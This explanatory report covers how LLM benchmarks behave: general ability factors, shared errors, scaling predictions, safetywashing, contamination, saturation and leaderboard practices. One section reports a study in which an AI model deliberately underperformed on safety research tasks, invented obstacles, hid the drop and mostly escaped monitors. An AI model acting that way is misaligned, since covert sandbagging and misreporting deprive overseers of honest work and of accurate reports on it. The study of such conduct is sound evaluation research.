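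The largest of these studies, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects from a single benchmark, MMLU. Correlations between subject scores ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. Xie and colleagues then estimated each model's general ability and its ability in each subject, and compared the rankings.

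| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

These figures overstate the agreement somewhat, because the method pulls each subject's ranking towards the general one unless the answers give strong evidence against it. The exceptions are therefore more informative than the perfect scores. When Xie and colleagues made all subjects share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

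In the item-level data, the fitted chance of a correct answer did not depend on ability, as measured by the general factor, for 2,589 of the questions. Models answered these correctly 17.1% of the time on average, below the 25% expected from guessing, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse. Virology had an especially high concentration of these questions. It was also the subject in which Gema and colleagues found the most faulty questions, so wrong answer keys probably explain some of these results.

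The general component is smaller on newer and more varied tests. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to results on benchmarks created since 2023, for models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data.

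That second component had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work by agents, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic made all five models at its positive end and OpenAI made all five at its negative end, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models. This probably made the data look more orderly than they were, because it assumes that models alike on some tests are alike on others.

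### What the general factor might be

Epoch describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

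A general factor can appear simply because models improve over time. Suppose that among models of the same generation, reading and maths scores are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a second generation of equal size scores 30 points higher on both tests, the correlation across all the models is 0.69. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect in its own data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The effect may explain why some benchmarks are highly correlated overall even though they rank current models differently.

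Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examined 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and found that the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for size. Size therefore explains only part of the correlation between tasks. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

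The thesis also argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size. Its evidence for this is mixed. A standard factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance. The preferred model, which includes size and converts scores to log-odds, split this into factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with log-odds and no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion to log-odds, rather than the control for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, so a linear analysis can be misleading about the number of factors.

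Correlations between tests can also be distorted when many of the models are related. Only about 2% of the models in Xie and colleagues' sample came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest were community variants, mostly built from a small set of closely related models. In the extreme case, thousands of slightly altered copies of two models would give a correlation close to 1 or −1 between any pair of tests, because the scores would cluster around two points. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that near-copies did not create their factor, although models with different names can still share a base model.

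Ilić and Gignac built nine of their 12 tests from MMLU questions and removed questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. Both choices favour a strong general factor. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests that overlap in subject matter is not the main cause of the correlations.

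Training data could make scores in different subjects correlate even without a common skill. A model trained on more web text will have been trained on more law and more medicine, and will do better on tests of both. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Intelligence tests are supposed to use tasks that are new to the person taking them, and it is hard to establish which tasks are new to a model.

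Epoch considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Experiments would be better evidence than correlations, because a researcher can train a model on some tasks and test it on others. In the 2021 T0 experiment, this kind of training improved performance on types of task that were absent from training, so at least some improvement transfers. Factor analysis of finished models cannot show how far it transfers in current models.

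### Wrong answers in common

Scores show how often two models fail, but not whether they fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the wrong answers of more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if both had picked at random among three wrong options.

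Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Competition between developers may therefore produce less variety than you would expect from the number of models.

Some of this agreement could come from the benchmarks. Suppose three of 100 questions have a wrong answer key, and good models give the truly correct answer to all three. Those three questions would account for a tenth of the 30 recorded errors of a model that scores 70%, but half of the six recorded errors of a model that scores 94%. Two strong models would then appear to share many mistakes on questions they both got right. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect, but the shared mistakes would be real.

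Shared errors weaken any method that uses one model to check another. An LLM judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer. Combining several models also helps less. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong on 20%, the same as one model alone.

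### Predicting new tasks from old ones

If a few components describe most benchmark results, they might also predict results on tasks outside the analysis. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this with 77 models from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which includes models of different sizes. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the models' benchmark scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

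Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. Researchers have to fit them separately for each family, because some families make better use of computation than others. Ruan and colleagues add a step in between:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

C is the training computation and S is the model's position on the components. The parameters θ and ν depend on the model family, and β and α on the task. Families can therefore differ in how much ability they gain from the same amount of computation, but models with the same S should do equally well on a new task. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with log C (R² above 0.9).

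The second equation needs only benchmark scores, so it also works for commercial models whose training computation is secret. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to accurately predict the results of stronger ones on two agent benchmarks. Programming scores had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks. The test was small, though, with only GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

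### Sudden gains with scale

The same method is relevant to a dispute about BIG-bench. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On modular arithmetic, for example, accuracy began to rise only once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. They called such abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on small models would give no warning.

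Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact matching gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Score under exact matching |
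|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

When the correct answer is a number with several digits, accuracy per digit could rise steadily over several generations of models while the exact-match score stayed near zero and then shot up. Counting wrong digits would show the progress earlier. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole number, and exact match is the relevant score for them, because they get little benefit from a model that gets only some of the digits right.

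Ruan and colleagues instead suggest that earlier studies tested too few models. With five models spread over a huge range of training computation, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. They re-examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With many more models, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. Scores from models barely above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin.

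Ruan and colleagues also published their predictions in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model they had used to fit the curves. The predictions held up well. Predictions based on training computation were much less accurate, probably because the models came from so many families.

This counters the claim that such gains are unpredictable, but the prediction requires a model's other benchmark scores. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model would have to estimate those scores first. The weaker models must also score slightly above chance, so the method cannot predict an ability that none of them shows. Predictable gains can still be fast. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's capability index, the leading score on ARC-AGI would rise from 20% to 80% in around eight months.

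### Several metrics on the same tasks

HELM lets analysts compare different qualities of a model on the same items. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated in all their scenarios. They measured both robustness and fairness as worst-case accuracy on altered inputs, with changes such as typos for robustness and a different dialect for fairness. Part of the correlation follows from these definitions, because a model that usually gets an item wrong is very unlikely to get it right in the worst case.

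The correlation between accuracy and robustness describes an average over many models, and individual models can depart from it widely. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% under the robustness changes. A buyer who relied on the correlation would have expected it to be one of the most robust models.

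A model can also rank first overall and still work much worse for some people than for others. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, was the most accurate at predicting the text of tweets. But it needed 2.114 bits per byte for tweets in African American English, about 40% more than the 1.506 it needed for tweets in White English (lower is better).

The relationship between accuracy and other metrics varied by task. On HellaSwag, more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated.

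### Safety benchmarks and general capability

If most benchmarks share a general component, a test described as a safety benchmark might mostly measure that component too. A company could then train a larger model, report a higher score and present the result as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named the practice and proposed a way to check for it:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag.
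2. Use the first principal component as each model's capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance.
3. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always means safer.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. Their reference point for high correlations is 0.675, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves. They also calculated the correlation with training computation for the 21 models where they could estimate it. The table shows the results for two tests that developers often use to measure alignment with human preferences.

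| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

By this measure, MT-Bench was as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability benchmark, as expected, since people prefer correct and competent answers. With only 26 models, the figures are imprecise. A correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so the Arena result does not clearly exceed the 0.40 threshold.

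Other kinds of safety test gave very different results. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose with capability. Among calibration metrics, the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, correlated closely with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone did not. On tests of hazardous knowledge, where a lower score counts as safer, more capable models did worse.

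Ren and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably guess which safety benchmarks are independent of capability, and recommend that every new benchmark report its correlation with capability. This takes little work and would make misleading claims harder to make. But a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as they acknowledge, because a test with random marks would also have one.

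A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful for measuring safety work. Suppose a new training method makes each of the 26 models refuse ten percentage points more harmful requests, without changing its other abilities. The models would keep the same order, so the correlation would not change, although all of them had become safer. To measure the method's effect, a researcher would compare each model with and without it. The correlation across models instead indicates whether ordinary progress in capability would have raised the score anyway.

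The result also depends on the models in the sample. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Such a wide range raises correlations for the same reason that mixing generations does. Among leading models of similar capability, differences in safety training could matter far more. A company choosing between two such models can learn little about which is safer from a correlation calculated over all 26.

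### The same work under two framings

A more direct test keeps the model and the work the same and changes only the stated purpose. OpenAI used this design in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), after staff saw its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt described the work as safety research and about 16% when the prompt called it capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

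General ability cannot explain the difference, because the same model did both versions. Ordinary sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain it either, because the gap depends on the purpose of the work. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

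If a suite contained equal numbers of both versions, the model would average about 13%, and this average would hide the gap. Factor analysis would probably not reveal it either, because a pattern found in one model adds little to the variance across hundreds. A low score on a single version would look like a lack of skill. Only the matched comparison shows that the model could have completed more of the safety work than it did.

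## When broad scores mislead, and how suites are kept up to date

GPT-6 Astra's score on the safety tasks understated its ability. Scores can also overstate ability, because a model trained on the test questions or its developer published only the best of many attempts. Other scores stop being informative because every leading model gets nearly everything right. These problems can affect many datasets in a suite at once, so maintainers have to keep changing their suites.

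### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text from the web, which includes published benchmarks and pages that discuss them. Most frontier developers do not release their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence of contamination.

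One way to check whether a model could have been trained on test questions is to search for them on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged an MMLU question if a search found a page with the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows that a developer could have trained on the question, but not that the developer did or that the training changed the model's answer.

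Another approach is to rewrite the items and test the model again. A model that memorised the original wording should do worse on the new version. PaCoST, a method that *LastingBench* (2025) describes, compares the model's confidence on the two versions instead of its accuracy.

A third approach uses newly written questions, often published after the model's training data ends. The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so the comparison needs a second model. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while a model trained before the old questions came out scores 75% and 70%. The new questions seem to be about five points harder, which leaves about five points of the first model's drop unexplained. This estimate is rough because harder questions may not lower both models' scores by the same amount.

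In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) deliberately contaminated models to measure the effect. The experiment used 2,048 invented tasks in SQL (a database language) and Python, in which the model chose one of four values to complete a piece of code. The right value depended on an arbitrary private list, so models could not work it out by reasoning, and those without the list scored about 25%. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. One adapter learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so each task had one score from an adapter that had seen its answer and one from an adapter that had not. The table shows the difference between the two scores in percentage points.

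| Model and language | Original task | Paraphrase | Restructured data or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Almost all of the gains from contamination remained when the tasks were paraphrased. Gemma's score on the SQL tasks was only about 0.4 points lower on the paraphrased version, although contamination had added more than ten. Comparing scores on original and rewritten tasks can therefore reveal that a model memorised the wording, but may miss a memorised answer. The experiment favoured this result because the paraphrases depended on the same private list. The sizes of the gains also depend on the training, which repeated each record 32 times, so they do not indicate how much contamination adds to a real MMLU score.

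Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training such models on benchmark questions with worked solutions greatly raised their scores, yet almost all the detection methods did about as well as random guessing. A negative result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

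### Whether breadth dilutes contamination

Contamination that adds eight points on one of ten equally weighted datasets raises the average by only 0.8 points, but contamination that adds four points on every dataset raises the average by four points, however many datasets there are. Averaging over ten datasets cuts the sampling error by about two thirds but doesn't reduce this shared error, so a four-point inflation would look like a very secure lead.

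Using many datasets probably repeats the problem of test questions appearing in training data more often than it dilutes it, because many of the datasets in a suite are public. For example, anyone who downloads MMLU gets all its subjects together. Adding a private or newly written dataset helps more than adding another public one, because it helps reveal models that do unusually well only on the public datasets.

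Contamination can also change a ranking even if every model trained on the same items, because some models can gain more from them than others. In Singh's experiment, Gemma gained 7.4 points more than Mistral on SQL, while Mistral gained 2.9 points more on Python. Some of this difference may come from the settings, since Gemma's SQL runs used a much higher temperature than the other runs.

### Saturated datasets

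To measure saturation, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 text benchmarks. If s₁ and s₅ are those scores and SE is the standard error of their difference, the saturation index is

exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows larger than the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, which counts as highly saturated.

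The total of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. They treated a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n, so 10,000 questions count as 100, to stop a few huge datasets from dominating. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a best score of 95.45% and a fifth-best of 93.94% on the benchmark's 198 questions. These scores give an index of 0.97 with the square root and 0.64 with all 198 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order is therefore more reliable than the total.

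The study's findings about the causes of saturation are also tentative. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test sets private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even a private test becomes easy once models have the skills it requires.

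A saturated dataset makes an average less informative. Suppose model A's true accuracy on a hard dataset of 200 items is 54% and model B's is 46%. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of A's lead is about 5 points, so A comes first about 95% of the time. If the average also includes a saturated dataset of 200 items on which both models have a true accuracy of 95%, A's expected lead halves from 8 points to 4, but its standard error falls only to 2.7 points. A then comes first about 93% of the time.

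A win rate makes the problem much worse, because chance decides the winner on the saturated dataset, which counts as much as the hard one. Model A wins both datasets only about 47% of the time, and about half the time each model wins one, so they tie.

The Vals AI table from September 2026 shows that a ranking can mean little once a benchmark is saturated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, came first, and MiniMax-M3 came 15th with 92.68%, fewer than six questions behind. Claude Fable 5.1 came ninth, although it led the Artificial Analysis index that week. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

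The next table gives the highest scores on three well-known benchmarks and on a smaller version of one of them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025, is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. The first three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* pages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Highest score | Place in the Artificial Analysis index |
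|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 89.8% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | Dropped in January 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | Dropped in September 2026 |
| HLE, text questions only | 2,158 | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026) | Replaced in October 2026 |
| HLE-Diamond, a refined subset | 1,000 | 80.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 10% of the weight |

The MMLU-Pro score is old because Artificial Analysis no longer runs the test. HLE-Diamond still separates the leaders, with GPT-6.2 Astra eight points behind Claude Fable 5.2, but little room remains above 80%.

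### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Picking the best result from many prompts, or from many versions of a model, overstates the model's accuracy. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers pick among versions at Chatbot Arena, using records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

The Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the version they chose. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

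How much a developer gains this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper puts the gain at about 100 rating points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

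Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who can choose the higher score benefits from that noise. The intervals were about ±20 points. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high, which matches LMArena's estimate.

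New votes would remove this lucky part of the gain, but not a real difference in how much voters like each version. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, but the version voters prefer may not be better at anything else. Before the paper came out, the Arena had criticised Meta for not making clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

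Developers also receive data from the Arena that they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result does not show an equal gain in human votes.

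The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as it has capacity to test. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear on this. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the Arena and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models in it.

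Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and allowing perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena chose the weaker remedy of marking a released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would correct for luck but would not show how many versions the developer rejected. On a public benchmark, a developer can test hundreds of versions on its own computers, and outsiders have no comparable records to examine.

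### The Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with downloadable weights. According to Dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard*, the first version used MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* contains a table of about 7,260 entries, last updated in June 2024.

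The second version replaced all six tests with harder ones: MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, the hardest problems in MATH, a test of following instructions, and a test of multi-step reasoning. Dataku gives saturation and contamination as the reasons. Hugging Face also said the earlier tests had become too easy, in an announcement quoted in Ahanova's *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard*. Hugging Face used 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run the major open models on the new tests, because their old scores could not carry over.

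The ranking was still unstable with the harder tests. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 entries on the MATH problems after finding that its software had rejected correct answers because of their format. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on that test rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. If the six tests had equal weight, the correction added less than a point to the average model's total. Some models still moved that far because the gains were uneven and thousands of models had similar totals.

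The leaderboard closed the following month. In a post on Hugging Face's site on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead", pointed readers to the many leaderboards the community had since built, and recommended looking first at Chatbot Arena. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also planned to stop taking new entries for its *Leaderboards* collection at the end of April 2025, while keeping past results visible.

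HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software working as well as they can, and the code and old leaderboards stay online. The team will not add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards, but outsiders may still contribute code for widely used models and tests. The policy gives no reason for the move to maintenance mode, though it says support for research collaborations ended for lack of time.

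A suite can stop working even if nobody changes it. HELM warns that companies may alter the interfaces its software uses or withdraw the models. Researchers can rerun an open model from 2022 if they have its weights, but they cannot rerun a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. HELM's old scores may be the only record of how withdrawn models performed under the same conditions as others.

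### What the remedies cost

Singh describes LiveBench as combining recently sourced questions, frequent updates and objective scoring. New questions reduce the chance that a model has trained on the answers, but they also make scores from different updates harder to compare. If a model scores 70% in January and its successor scores 72% on new questions in June, the difference may come from the questions. To check, the evaluator would have to run the older model on the June questions too, which costs money and may be impossible if the model is no longer available. Models trained after the questions are released may also have trained on them.

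Adding new questions to a benchmark does not necessarily make it harder. LiveCodeBench continually collects new programming problems, but Artificial Analysis still dropped it from its index in January 2026, along with MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025.

A private test set is harder for developers to train on, and its scores stay comparable for as long as the questions stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index in September, it doubled the weight of held-out tests to 40% to make the index harder to game. It counted three tests as held-out, but only the solutions are private for one of them. Outsiders cannot check a private test's questions or answer key the way Gema and colleagues checked MMLU's. The questions are also not fully private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

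A suite can keep some questions public and others private. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, describes how Humanity's Last Exam does this. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, its developer may have tuned it to the public set. Comparing the scores can reveal this without hiding the whole test, but the private set must be large enough to measure the gap. With 200 questions in each set and scores near 50%, a five-point gap is only one standard error.

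Replacing tasks is the most direct remedy for saturation, but it also does the most damage to comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. By the November version, all ten evaluations from January had been removed or changed. The company said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that the leading models were improving too fast to wait longer.

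These replacements can make progress look like decline:

- The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 arrived, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports.
- Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June. By September, its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53 on version 4.3.
- Even a change of graders matters. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after updating the LLM judges and one test, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

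The table compares the options.

| Approach | Main benefit | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the questions | Less contamination | Older models must take each new set |
| Keep the questions private | Harder to train on the test | None while the set is unchanged, but outsiders cannot check it |
| Replace the tasks | Leading models can be told apart again | Totals from different versions cannot be compared |
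| Leave the suite unchanged | Old and new scores share one scale | None, but the scale stops separating new models |

When publishers replace a test, they can preserve some comparability with old scores by running some models on both tests, then linking the two scales with the statistical method that Epoch AI uses. They need to do this before the old test saturates. If all the models that took both tests scored between 92% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, the differences between those scores would be mostly noise, and the link would be too weak to compare a 2024 model with a 2026 one. Including some weaker models whose scores vary widely on both tests would strengthen the link.
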